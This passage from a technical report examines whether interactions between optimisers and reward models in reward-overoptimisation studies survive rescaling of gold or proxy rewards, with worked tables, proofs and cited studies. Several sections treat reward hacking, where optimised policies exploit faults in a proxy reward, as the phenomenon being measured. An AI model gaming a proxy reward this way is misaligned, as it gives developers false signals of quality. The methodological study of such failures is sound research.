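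Many comparisons include only two optimisers, best-of-n and one form of RL. Consistent ordering *is* then enough, however many reward models there are. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) proved this for tables without ties in *Which Young tableaux can represent an outer sum?* ("outer sum" is their name for an additive table). A proof that also covers ties can borrow an idea from *A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"* (Bogart and West, 1997), a paper about intervals on a line.

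Suppose that RL beats best-of-n under every reward model. Treat each reward model as an interval that starts at its mean with best-of-n and ends at its mean with RL. The length of the interval is RL's advantage, so we need an increasing rescaling that makes every interval equally long. If both optimisers rank the reward models in the same order, the intervals end in the same order as they start. Here is an example:

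| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n** | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **RL** | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| **RL's advantage** | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

We can go through the six means from lowest to highest and give each one a new value, making every interval 1 unit long:

- 1.0 starts interval 1. Give it the value 0, so interval 1 must end at 1.
- 1.2 starts interval 2. It needs a value between 0 and 1, say 0.4, so interval 2 must end at 1.4.
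- 1.5 ends interval 1, so its value is 1.
- 2.0 starts interval 3. It needs a value between 1 and 1.4, say 1.2, so interval 3 must end at 2.2.
- 2.6 ends interval 2, so its value is 1.4.
- 2.8 ends interval 3, so its value is 2.2.

The rescaled means are 0, 0.4 and 1.2 for best-of-n and 1, 1.4 and 2.2 for RL. RL's advantage is now 1 under every reward model, and the six means are still in their original order.

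The procedure never fails, because there is always room for a new value below the next end that is due. Intervals that start later also end later, so each end has a higher value than the one before it, and we always place a new start below the next end. If no interval is open, we can use any higher value. If best-of-n wins throughout, we swap the two optimisers.

Some ties do not prevent a rescaling from making the table additive. If one interval starts where another ends, those endpoints receive the same value. If two reward models tie with both optimisers, they share an interval. But if two reward models tie with best-of-n and differ with RL, one interval contains the other, and no increasing rescaling can make their lengths equal. Likewise, the interaction is removable only if the optimisers tie under all the reward models or none. If they tie under all, the table is already additive.

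Bogart and West connect their theorem to semiorders, which are rankings where one item ranks above another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold of 1 unit. Here the threshold is RL's advantage over best-of-n, so on the new scale, best-of-n with one reward model beats RL with another only if the first reward model's score is more than 1 unit higher than the second's.

In studies that compare best-of-n with RL, we can classify the interaction without a solver. We rank the reward models by mean gold reward, once with best-of-n and once with RL. If the two rankings match and the same optimiser gives the higher mean gold reward under every reward model, any interaction is removable. If either condition fails, the interaction is essential.

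A single pair of reward models that changes order makes the whole interaction essential, and three reward models form 3 pairs while ten form 45. A study with more reward models is therefore more likely to find an essential interaction by accident, for example because noise has swapped two that are almost equally good. Naming the pairs that change order would be more informative than giving the whole table one label.

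The guarantee no longer holds when a study adds a third optimiser, such as a second RL algorithm, or best-of-n at another value of n if the study treats each value as a separate optimiser. An essential interaction stays essential when researchers add rows or columns, but a removable one may not stay removable.

### Searching for a scale and testing on it

The feasibility test gives a yes-or-no result, which can change if noise swaps the order of two means. In 1965, the statistician Joseph Kruskal proposed searching for the order-preserving transformation that brings the data as close as possible to additivity. The search starts with trial scores for the rows and columns. It adds each row score to each column score, finds the values closest to these sums that keep the order of the data, and calculates the remaining discrepancy (the "stress"). It then adjusts the scores to reduce it and repeats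 these steps until the stress stops falling.

Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, used a program based on this method to rescale ratings from 300 students. The students rated how much they would like a person described by two adjectives, with five choices for each adjective. An adjective made more difference when the other one was likable. Rescaling reduced this interaction from 5.0% of the total variance to 0.4%. The students' impressions could have been nonadditive, or they could have been additive and distorted by the rating scale.

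Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky's 1971 book, which became a standard reference on conjoint measurement, favoured attributing an interaction to the rating scale whenever rescaling could remove it. Birnbaum called this view extreme. Searching for such a rescaling means assuming an additive model, so a successful search cannot show that the model is right.

Birnbaum then asked people to rate the *difference* in likableness between two people, on a scale where 5 meant no difference. Replacing "mean" with "trustworthy" produced an average rating of 7.46 when the person was also sincere and 6.34 when the person was also phony. Under an additive model, these ratings would be equal, and no increasing rescaling can make two different ratings equal. Two other sets of adjectives gave the same pattern. Birnbaum concluded that the interaction was real and that researchers should not remove it by rescaling.

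This is good evidence that a removable interaction can reflect something about the underlying quantity. In a similar experiment on proxy failure, judges could say which of two improvements in output quality is larger, instead of only saying which output is better.

The search can also hide a crossover. In a later note, Birnbaum (1982), in *On rescaling data to fit the model*, gives an example with four rows and two columns:

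| Row | Original data | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| a₂ | 5, 8 | 6, 8 |
| a₃ | 6, 7 | 6, 8 |
| a₄ | 9, 10 | 10, 12 |

The rescaled table is perfectly additive, although the original has a crossover in which row a₃ is higher than row a₂ in the first column and lower in the second. The transformation removes the crossover by giving 5 and 6 the same value, and 7 and 8 the same value. This is possible because Kruskal's search allows transformations with flat stretches, which the feasibility test rules out by requiring a gap between different means.

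Birnbaum mainly criticised a 1979 procedure by Edward Carterette and Norman Anderson. They fitted a separate transformation to each repetition of an experiment, then ran an ordinary significance test for an interaction on the transformed scores, "as though no parameters were estimated". That test assumes that the scale was fixed in advance, but Carterette and Anderson had chosen theirs to make the data look additive, and had not shown that the test still worked.

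With two optimisers, if the means have consistent orders, a search over rescalings of the cell means can always reduce the interaction to exactly zero. A test on the rescaled means would therefore find no interaction even if one existed. But the error need not be in this direction. In one of Carterette and Anderson's analyses, the test statistic rose after the transformation because the search had minimised stress rather than the statistic.

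Using a separate transformation for each repetition makes the problem worse. In experiments on proxy failure, each repetition might be a training run with a different random seed. If each run had its own scale, the same gold reward would stand for different levels of quality in different runs, and the search would have more opportunities to merge inconvenient values.

Researchers could choose the scale using one set of runs and test for an interaction using a separate set. They could also simulate the whole procedure, including the search for a scale, to estimate how often it gives a false result. Birnbaum preferred tests that reach the same conclusion on every increasing scale. Checks for crossovers and double cancellation have this property, but both need a way to allow for noise in the means. Dunn and Anderson attempt to provide one with their monotonic linear model.

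## Does it matter whether scores are transformed before or after averaging?

Yes, rescaling each output's score before averaging can have a different effect from rescaling the cell mean. The sign rule for two-by-two tables covers only rescalings of the mean. Rescaling individual scores can remove some crossovers, which no rescaling of the means can remove. It can also fail to remove interactions that rescaling the means removes easily.

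The order matters when the outputs in a cell vary in quality. Suppose one system always produces responses with a reward 1 point above that of a baseline response. Another produces half its responses 2 points below the baseline and half 4 points above it. Both systems average 1 point above the baseline, so converting their mean rewards into win rates with the Bradley–Terry formula gives 73% for both. But judges compare individual responses. The second system's responses would win 12% of the time in the bad half and 98% in the good half, which averages 55%.

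If Y is the score of an output and g is the formula for the win rate, g(mean of Y) is 73% for both systems, but the mean of g(Y) is 73% for one and 55% for the other. The two calculations always agree if g is a straight line or if all the outputs in a cell have the same score. A team that reports win rates instead of mean reward has transformed each output's score before averaging. We therefore can't use the rule for cell means to determine whether a crossover in mean reward would also appear in win rates.

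### The interaction at every threshold

To see what an output-level transformation can do, we need the whole distribution of scores in each cell. The cumulative distribution function F(y) is the share of outputs that score y or less. Let F₁₁ be this function for optimiser 1 with reward model 1, and so on, and define the same contrast that we used for the means:

D(y) = F₁₁(y) − F₁₂(y) − F₂₁(y) + F₂₂(y).

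Suppose that all scores lie between a and b, and that g is smooth and increasing. The value g(Y) equals g(a) plus all the increases in g between a and Y. We can write this as

g(Y) = g(a) + ∫ g′(y) · 1[Y > y] dy,

where the integral runs from a to b and 1[Y > y] is 1 if the output scores above y and 0 otherwise. Averaging over outputs replaces that indicator with the share of outputs above y, which is 1 − F(y):

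mean of g(Y) = g(a) + ∫ g′(y) [1 − F(y)] dy.

Now take the interaction contrast of the four means. The terms g(a) and 1 each appear twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving

**interaction contrast in mean g(Y) = −∫ g′(y) D(y) dy.**

The quantity −D(y) is itself an interaction contrast, for the share of outputs that score above y. The identity therefore says that the contrast on any scale is a weighted total of the contrasts at every threshold. The scale g supplies the weights, which are large where g is steep and small where it is flat. There are three cases:

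- If D is zero everywhere, the contrast is zero on every increasing scale.
- If D is positive in some places and negative in others, the contrast can have either sign. We can make g steep where D is positive to get a negative contrast, or steep where D is negative to get a positive one. A suitable mixture of those two scales gives a contrast of exactly zero, so an output-level transformation can remove the interaction.
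- If D is nonzero somewhere but never changes sign, the contrast has the same sign on every increasing scale, and no output-level transformation can remove it.

In a larger table, a single transformation must make all the two-by-two contrasts zero at once. This is again a linear-programming problem. The unknowns are the gaps in g between neighbouring scores, which must all be positive, and each contrast gives one equation. With thousands of distinct scores and only a few equations, the solver will often find a transformation, but the resulting scale may be too jagged to be meaningful.

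### Yes/no outcomes

Some experiments record only whether each output exploited a fault in the proxy. Here are made-up rates of exploitation:

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n** | 10% | 25% |
| **RL** | 25% | 50% |

RL adds 15 percentage points under reward model 1 and 25 under reward model 2, so the contrast is 10 points. If we code each outcome as 0 or 1, applying a transformation g before averaging only replaces those two numbers with g(0) and g(1). The mean becomes g(0) + [g(1) − g(0)] × rate, and the contrast is multiplied by g(1) − g(0). Since g(1) is larger than g(0), no transformation of individual outputs' scores can remove an interaction in rates or change its sign.

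Converting the exploitation rates to logits removes this interaction. The odds of exploitation are 1/9, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, so RL triples the odds under either reward model. A single output either exploited the proxy or did not, so it has no logit of its own. For this reason, Berrington de González and Cox define interaction for yes/no outcomes through a function of the probability.

As with the mentoring programme, an interaction in rates can matter even if it disappears when the rates are converted to logits. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) says that this holds for memory experiments only if recall rates are interesting in their own right, for instance because they predict performance on other memory tasks. Exploitation rates probably meet this condition, since developers want fewer exploits.

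A crossover in rates survives both kinds of rescaling because each keeps the order of the rates. But when researchers create a yes/no outcome by choosing a threshold on the gold score, this result holds only for that threshold. The identity shows that whenever D changes sign, a different threshold can give an interaction of the opposite sign.

### A crossover that disappears

Suppose that best-of-n always scores 2 under reward model A, while RL scores 1 with probability 0.75 and 8 with probability 0.25. Under reward model B, best-of-n always scores 4 and RL always scores 2. The table gives the cell means on three scales:

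| Scale for each output | Best-of-n, A | RL, A | Best-of-n, B | RL, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 2.75 | 4 | 2 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Scores 1, 2, 4, 8 become 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

On the raw scale, RL has the higher mean under A and best-of-n has the higher mean under B. Applying an increasing function to the means cannot change this. For instance, taking logarithms after averaging still leaves RL ahead under A, by 1.46 to 1. But if we take logarithms before averaging, best-of-n has the higher mean under both reward models. B also becomes the better reward model with both optimisers, whereas on the raw scale A is better with RL.

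The mean logarithms still show an interaction, because best-of-n wins by 0.25 under A and by 1 under B. The scale in the last row removes it, with best-of-n winning by 1 under both. We can find this scale from D, which is −0.75 between scores of 1 and 2, +1.25 between 2 and 4, and +0.25 between 4 and 8. For the contrast to be zero, 0.75 times the first gap in g must equal 1.25 times the second plus 0.25 times the third. Gaps of 2, 1 and 1 satisfy this.

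The interaction in the raw means is essential by the usual definition, which considers only rescalings of cell means. Under A, three of every four RL outputs score 1 and the fourth scores 8, while all four best-of-n outputs score 2. Whether RL really does better depends on whether the one 8 makes up for the three 1s, and the order of the scores alone cannot settle that. The blog post *Ordinal data* (2025) uses medical outcomes to illustrate the general problem. A death is worse than a heart attack, but to compare two groups of patients we may need to know whether it is worse than two heart attacks, or ten, or fifty.

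Test scores provide an example of an interaction that depends on the choice of scale. In the United States, the average gap in reading scores between black and white children grows during the first years of school, which is an interaction between group and school grade. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) applied order-preserving transformations to scores from two national surveys. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced that growth during the early school years in the other.

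Changing the scale can generally reverse an interaction more easily than a simple difference. In the preliminary working paper *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, Nielsen (2015) calculated how far the true scale would have to depart from the published one to reverse a result. Reversing the black–white reading gap in a 1997 survey required a departure of at least 2 standard deviations somewhere on the scale. In two other surveys, a departure of 0.15 standard deviations could reverse the *change* in the reading gap between income groups.

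### Crossovers that survive both kinds of rescaling

To rule out a reversal like the one under reward model A, we need one optimiser to do better across the whole distribution. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. One optimiser dominates another if, for every threshold, the share of its outputs that score above the threshold is at least as large as the other's, and for at least one threshold it is larger.

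Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, give an invented example in which Marines and college students rate how often they feel sad. These are the percentages of each group at or below each answer, in two versions of the data:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1, Marines** | 30 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
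| **Version 1, students** | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| **Version 2, Marines** | 40 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| **Version 2, students** | 5 | 17 | 36 | 80 | 100 |

In version 1, the students' distribution dominates, so the students have the higher average sadness under any increasing numbering of the answers. In version 2, numbering the answers from 1 to 5 also gives the students the higher average (3.62 against 2.75). But 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students, so a scale that puts "always" far enough above "often" would reverse the comparison.

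One distribution of scores has a higher mean than another on every increasing scale exactly when it dominates the other, as Bond and Lang (2016) explain in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. A crossover between optimisers therefore survives every increasing output-level transformation if a different optimiser dominates under each reward model. It also survives any later rescaling of the means, because that keeps their order. If dominance fails under either reward model, some increasing transformation reverses the optimisers' order under that model.

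In the example with reward models A and B, best-of-n dominates under B, but neither optimiser dominates under A. If RL's lower score under A had been 2 instead of 1, RL would have dominated there. The crossover would then have remained after taking logarithms, with mean log scores under A of 1.5 for RL and 1 for best-of-n.

Opposite dominance also fixes the sign of the interaction contrast, because it prevents D from changing sign. It is not necessary for an unambiguous change in a gap, although Nielsen's working paper presents it as a requirement. In the table of exploitation rates, RL has the higher rate under both reward models, yet the contrast is positive on every output-level scale.

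Opposite dominance occurs in real data. *The Income-Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality* (Nielsen, 2016) compared the test scores of American teenagers from the top and bottom fifths of household income in 1980 and 1997. In reading, the 1997 distribution dominated the 1980 one among low-income teenagers, while the 1980 distribution dominated among high-income teenagers. The gap therefore narrowed on every increasing scale, although a standard analysis of the same surveys had found a negligible change. In mathematics, the scores of the weakest low-income students fell while those of stronger low-income students rose, so neither distribution dominated for that group, and the conclusion depends on how much weight the scale gives to the lowest scores.

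Dominance fails easily when one optimiser's rewards vary more than the other's. Suppose that under one reward model, gold rewards are normally distributed, with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.0 for best-of-n, and mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.5 for RL. Best-of-n has the higher mean reward. If we convert each reward r to odds, exp(r), the mean odds are exp(mean reward + variance/2), which is about 5.5 for best-of-n and 8.4 for RL. Bond and Lang prove that whenever two normal distributions have different standard deviations, some increasing transformation reverses the order of their means.

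Applied strictly, this result would rule out almost every comparison of means, since two standard deviations are almost never exactly equal. Berrington de González and Cox would usually ignore the result if the two cumulative distribution functions cross more than about 2 standard deviations from the means, because real data are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far into the tails. This seems reasonable unless the transformation gives extreme scores a great deal of weight. For two normal distributions, the number of standard deviations from each mean to the crossing is the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. In the example it is 0.4, so the crossing is well inside both distributions.

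Coarse ratings can also hide a failure of dominance. In another of Bond and Lang's examples, 20% of group A are in the lowest of three happiness categories, 60% in the middle and 20% in the top. The figures for group B are 19%, 53% and 28%, so B dominates in the reported categories. But fitting a normal distribution to the underlying happiness gives B a larger standard deviation as well as a higher mean, and the fitted distributions cross at the 13th percentile. The same could happen with a judge who rates outputs as poor, acceptable or good.

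Readers can check for dominance only if researchers publish the individual gold scores, or at least the share of outputs above each of many thresholds, because a table of cell means doesn't contain enough information.

### Additivity on every scale

Economists have studied the opposite question, which is when the absence of an interaction survives every transformation of the outputs. They studied it because of difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome changes over time in a treated group and an untreated group. The method assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without the treatment, the mean outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups, so there would have been no interaction between group and time. This assumption can hold for wages but fail for their logarithms.

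Roth and Sant'Anna (2023) proved in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form* that parallel trends holds under every strictly monotonic transformation of the outcome if and only if a similar condition holds for the cumulative distribution functions. In this report's notation, D(y) must be zero at every y. This is necessary because, by the identity, a transformation that is steep where D is nonzero and nearly flat elsewhere would produce an interaction.

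They also showed that a population satisfies this condition essentially only if it divides into two subgroups. In one, treatment is as good as randomly assigned, and in the other, the distribution of untreated outcomes does not change over time. The equivalent for optimisers and reward models is a mixture in which a fixed share of outputs have scores that depend on the reward model but not on the optimiser, and the rest have scores that depend on the optimiser but not on the reward model.

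This differs from adding two effects, which gives additivity on the raw scale but usually not in logarithms. There is no obvious reason why real optimisers and reward models would produce the mixture instead. Roth and Sant'Anna provide tests that can reject the condition on D, and a similar test could check it for gold scores.

Another approach defines the interaction so that it does not depend on the score's scale. *A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (2024) models the share of outcomes at or below each threshold and assumes that these shares become additive after a fixed transformation, such as the logit. An increasing rescaling of the scores only relabels the thresholds, so it cannot create or remove an interaction. However, the result can still depend on how researchers choose to transform the shares. For example, the exploitation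 rates in the earlier table interact as percentages but not as logits.

### Heavy-tailed gold scores

Whether outputs are transformed before or after averaging matters most when a few extreme outputs contribute much of the mean. This is typical of heavy-tailed distributions, in which the share of outputs above y falls more slowly than any exponential as y grows. When two independent draws from such a distribution have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

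For example, suppose RL scores 1,000 on one output in every 1,000 and 1 on the rest, while best-of-n always scores 1.5. RL has the higher mean score, at about 2.0, but best-of-n has the higher mean base-10 logarithm, at 0.176 compared with 0.003 for RL. The rare score of 1,000 gives RL its higher raw mean but barely changes its mean logarithm. An experiment that samples 500 outputs from RL has a 61% chance of missing that score, in which case best-of-n would appear better on both scales.

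An optimiser can produce such a change without altering the policy much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from it. These policies raise the probability of scoring above a very high level t to about c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the mean however large t is, while the KL distance shrinks towards zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues were concerned with proxy rewards that rise this way while true quality stays the same, but the mathematics applies to any heavy-tailed score, including a gold score.

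Their measurements give some evidence that scores on the usual reward scale have light tails. They used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal, which means light tails. A smaller reward model also gave approximately normal scores on random text, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They tested only two open models, both as proxies, so the results do not show that the gold scores in any particular experiment have light tails after optimisation.

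Whether a score has heavy tails also depends on its scale. If rewards are normally distributed, their exponentials follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. An experiment's mean reward could therefore be well behaved even though its mean odds depend on a handful of outputs. Win rates against a fixed baseline cannot have this problem, because no output can win more than 100% of the time.

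## Which changes of scale make sense for gold reward?

A gold reward learned from preferences has a natural unit but no natural zero. Comparisons of average raw scores don't depend on where we put the zero, but logarithms, square roots and win rates do. A claim about an interaction on one of these scales is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

### What one point of gold reward means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. A response with a 1-point lead therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, whether both responses are poor or both are excellent.

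The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of code scores 1, we therefore cannot tell from the scores which response is better. If every cell of an experiment uses the same prompts, the arbitrary amounts shift all the cell means equally and cancel when we subtract one mean from another. They do not cancel if different cells use different prompts.

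The unit of gold reward depends on an assumption about noise. Aouad and colleagues write the preference model with a noise parameter that divides the reward difference. Multiplying that parameter and all the rewards by 10 leaves every preference probability unchanged, so we cannot separate the two from comparisons alone. Reward is in log-odds units only if we fix the noise parameter at 1. Aouad and colleagues did this when they simulated noisy judges, and 33.6% of their 300,000 simulated labels differed from those the gold scores alone would have given.

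Many experiments, including those of Aouad and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, also divide gold rewards by a standard deviation. Dividing every cell by the same number preserves the order of the means and the sign of every contrast, but it changes the odds that a one-point difference represents. If the standard deviation was 2, a difference of one normalised point is 2 points of log-odds, which means an 88% chance of preference instead of the 73% for one point of log-odds. Readers can undo this only if the paper gives the standard deviation. Dividing each reward model's column by its own standard deviation is riskier, because it puts each column on a different scale and can create or remove interactions, including crossovers.

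The log-odds reading also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's implied preference probabilities with the verdicts of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The relationship between the two weakened once the implied probability passed about 80%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.4. Fu and colleagues were optimising against that reward model, so a gold model that nobody optimises against may stay accurate beyond that point. Even so, a gold difference of 5 points is weak evidence for the 99.3% preference that the formula gives.

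### Odds, win rates and ranks

The next table converts reward into three other scales. A reward's rank is the percentage of the starting policy's responses that score below it, assuming that their rewards are normally distributed around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward above the baseline | Odds of beating the baseline | Win rate against the baseline | Rank in the starting policy |
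|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 99.9% |

The step from 2 to 3 accounts for a third of the total improvement in reward, two thirds of the improvement in odds, and only 4% of the improvement in rank. An optimiser that improves already good outputs will therefore look impressive when measured in odds and almost useless when measured in ranks.

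*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls the rank a "calibrated reward". Rank depends only on the order of the responses to a prompt, so strictly increasing transformations of the scores don't change it, even if the transformation differs between prompts. It therefore needs no zero or unit, but it does need a reference policy. An interaction in mean rank can also have the opposite sign to the interaction in mean reward.

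Papers use "win rate" for both of the last two columns. Wang and colleagues also used a third version, in which a response won on helpfulness only if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4, then fits them with the curve Gao and colleagues used for gold reward under RL. The substitution matters least near 50%. Between 30% and 70%, the win rate is almost a linear function of the log-odds, with an error of about 1 percentage point at most. Nearer to 0% or 100%, the two scales can easily lead to different conclusions about an interaction.

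A win rate also depends on the opponent. In the opening section's example, the odds of beating a baseline response were 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction contrast in win rates was −3.3 points. If we replace the baseline with a stronger response that beats the old one at odds of 4 to 1, the odds fall to 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the win rates fall to 20%, 33.3%, 33.3% and 50%. The contrast becomes +3.3 points, although none of the systems has changed.

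Some win rates are not rescalings of a single score. The AlpacaEval benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length. One model that Fu and colleagues trained wrote answers 1.7 times as long as the starting model's. It won 53.8% of comparisons against the starting model before the adjustment and 47.6% after. An increasing rescaling cannot change which model ranks higher, so an interaction that disappears after length control need not be removable.

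### Why pooled prompts need a baseline

Prompt offsets cancel in averages of raw reward, but they stop cancelling when researchers apply a nonlinear transformation to each output before averaging. Here is a made-up example with two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean reward | Mean of exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n** | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| **RL** | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| **Best-of-n, prompt 2 raised by 3** | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 13.7 |
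| **RL, prompt 2 raised by 3** | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 45.5 |

Adding 3 to every score on prompt 2 changes no preference probability. Best-of-n still leads by 0.25 in mean reward, but it no longer leads in mean exp(reward), because the arbitrary offset multiplies prompt 2's weight in that mean by about 20.

Subtracting a reference reward for the same prompt from each response's reward cancels the offset. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea to define a policy's value relative to a reference policy, so the value stays the same when the reward shifts by any amount that depends only on the prompt. The choice of reference still affects the result. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Refusing is rarely helpful, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th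 percentile of their rewards.

### "Log gold reward" is not one scale

Experimenters often set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero, so the logarithm of a cell mean is the logarithm of the improvement over the initial policy. This scale is reasonable if we want to say that RL improved gold reward three times as much as best-of-n did. But overoptimisation can push a cell mean below zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

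To include those cells, researchers have to add a constant first. Berrington de González and Cox list logarithms and simple powers as the usual transformations for positive outcomes, "occasionally with a translated origin". The constant can determine the sign of the interaction, as these made-up cell means show:

| Scale | Best-of-n, model 1 | Best-of-n, model 2 | RL, model 1 | RL, model 2 | Contrast |
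|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | +0.20 |
| log(x) | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.31 |
| log(x + 1) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.74 | +0.05 |
| log(x + 0.4) | −0.51 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

The contrast in log(x + c) is zero when (0.2 + c)(1.1 + c) = (0.5 + c)(0.6 + c), which gives c = 0.4. Any smaller c that keeps all four values of x + c positive gives a negative contrast, and any larger c gives a positive one. Someone who chooses c after seeing the results can therefore determine the sign of the interaction.

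Taking exponentials of the cell means avoids this difficulty. Adding a constant to every cell mean multiplies all four exponentials by the same positive number, so the contrast keeps its sign, which is positive in this example.

### What the curvature of a scale can settle

Sometimes we know the general shape of a rescaling but not its formula. A concave rescaling, such as the logarithm or square root, flattens out as reward rises. Suppose one optimiser is better under both reward models, and one reward model is better with both optimisers. If the better optimiser's lead is smaller under the better reward model, it stays smaller after any concave rescaling.

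To prove this, let a and b be the worse optimiser's means under the worse and better reward models, so a < b. Let the better optimiser lead by s under the worse reward model and by t under the better one, with t < s. For any increasing concave function g:

- g(b + t) − g(b) ≤ g(a + t) − g(a), because a concave function rises no more over a step that starts higher.
- g(a + t) − g(a) < g(a + s) − g(a), because g is increasing and t < s.

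The lead under the better reward model is therefore still smaller on the new scale. This holds for log(x + c) with any constant c that keeps the means positive, so no choice of c can reverse a narrowing lead.

Concave scales do not always preserve a widening lead. In the example with logarithms, RL leads by 0.4 under reward model 1 and by 0.6 under reward model 2. One concave scale preserves that interaction, another removes it and a third reverses it. The rule is reversed for convex scales, which get steeper as reward rises. All of them preserve a widening lead.

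Loftus stated both versions in 1978 without proof. His curves went from true quality to the measured score, whereas the proof above goes from the measured score to true quality. If gold reward flattens out as true quality rises, then quality is a convex function of gold reward, so a lead that widens as gold reward rises also widens in true quality. In his example about forgetting, condition 1's lead narrowed as scores rose, so knowing that the curve flattened out could not settle the question.

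Loftus also warned that an S-shaped curve gives no more protection than any other increasing curve, because it steepens in one part and flattens in another. A win rate is an S-shaped function of reward, but it flattens above 50%. If every cell beats the baseline, a lead that narrows in mean reward therefore also narrows when we convert the means to win rates. The logarithm of the win rate is concave everywhere, so the lead narrows on that scale whether or not every cell beats the baseline. Neither guarantee holds if we transform each output's reward before averaging.

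### Rescaling the proxy can change the experiment

Rescaling gold reward after an experiment changes only the scores of the existing outputs, whereas rescaling the proxy reward before optimisation can change which outputs the optimiser produces.

Best-of-n is immune. A strictly increasing transformation leaves the same response on top in every draw, so every best-of-n cell keeps its gold reward. RL responds to the sizes of the differences as well as their order. Here is a made-up case with three responses that the starting policy produces equally often:

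| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw proxy reward** | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Sigmoid of proxy reward** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Gold reward** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), maps the proxy reward r to a value between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 gives a mean gold reward of −0.62 with either version of the proxy. Exponential tilting, the idealised form of RL, gives −0.90 with the raw proxy and −0.02 with the sigmoid (both at β = 1). Best-of-4 therefore does better than tilting with the raw proxy but worse with the sigmoid. A researcher who counted the two versions as different reward models would report a crossover.

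This is partly because the sigmoid shrinks the differences, which weakens the optimisation. Raising β to 10 partly offsets this, and tilting then gives −0.22. No value of β makes the two proxies equivalent, because the sigmoid shrinks the gap between responses 2 and 3 much more than the gap between responses 1 and 2.

The scale of the proxy can account for the whole difference between best-of-n and idealised RL. Let F be a response's rank in the starting policy, scaled from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies each response's starting probability by n × F^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. If we use log F as the proxy reward and set β = n − 1, tilting's factor of exp(β × proxy reward) is also F^(n−1). The constant n disappears when the probabilities are normalised, so the two policies are identical. Balashankar and colleagues note that using the logarithm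 of the calibrated reward in RL recovers the objective of methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n. In this sense, an experiment that finds a difference between best-of-n and tilting on the same reward model has compared two scales for one proxy.

In the idealised version, multiplying the proxy by a constant is equivalent to changing β, but real RL algorithms complicate this. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to have no effect on best-of-n and probably none on their RL runs, because the training algorithm adjusts for the overall size of the loss. Most of those runs had no KL penalty. When there is one, scaling up the reward also makes the penalty relatively weaker. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the proxy by a positive constant has almost no effect, though a nonlinear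 transformation still matters.

Fu and colleagues tested several scales by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. After one pass through the training prompts, they measured length-controlled win rates against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3:

| Scale of the proxy reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
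| Logarithm of the sigmoid, after subtracting a reference | 47.6% |
| Running minimum mapped to 0 and running maximum to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, after subtracting a reference | 70.8% |

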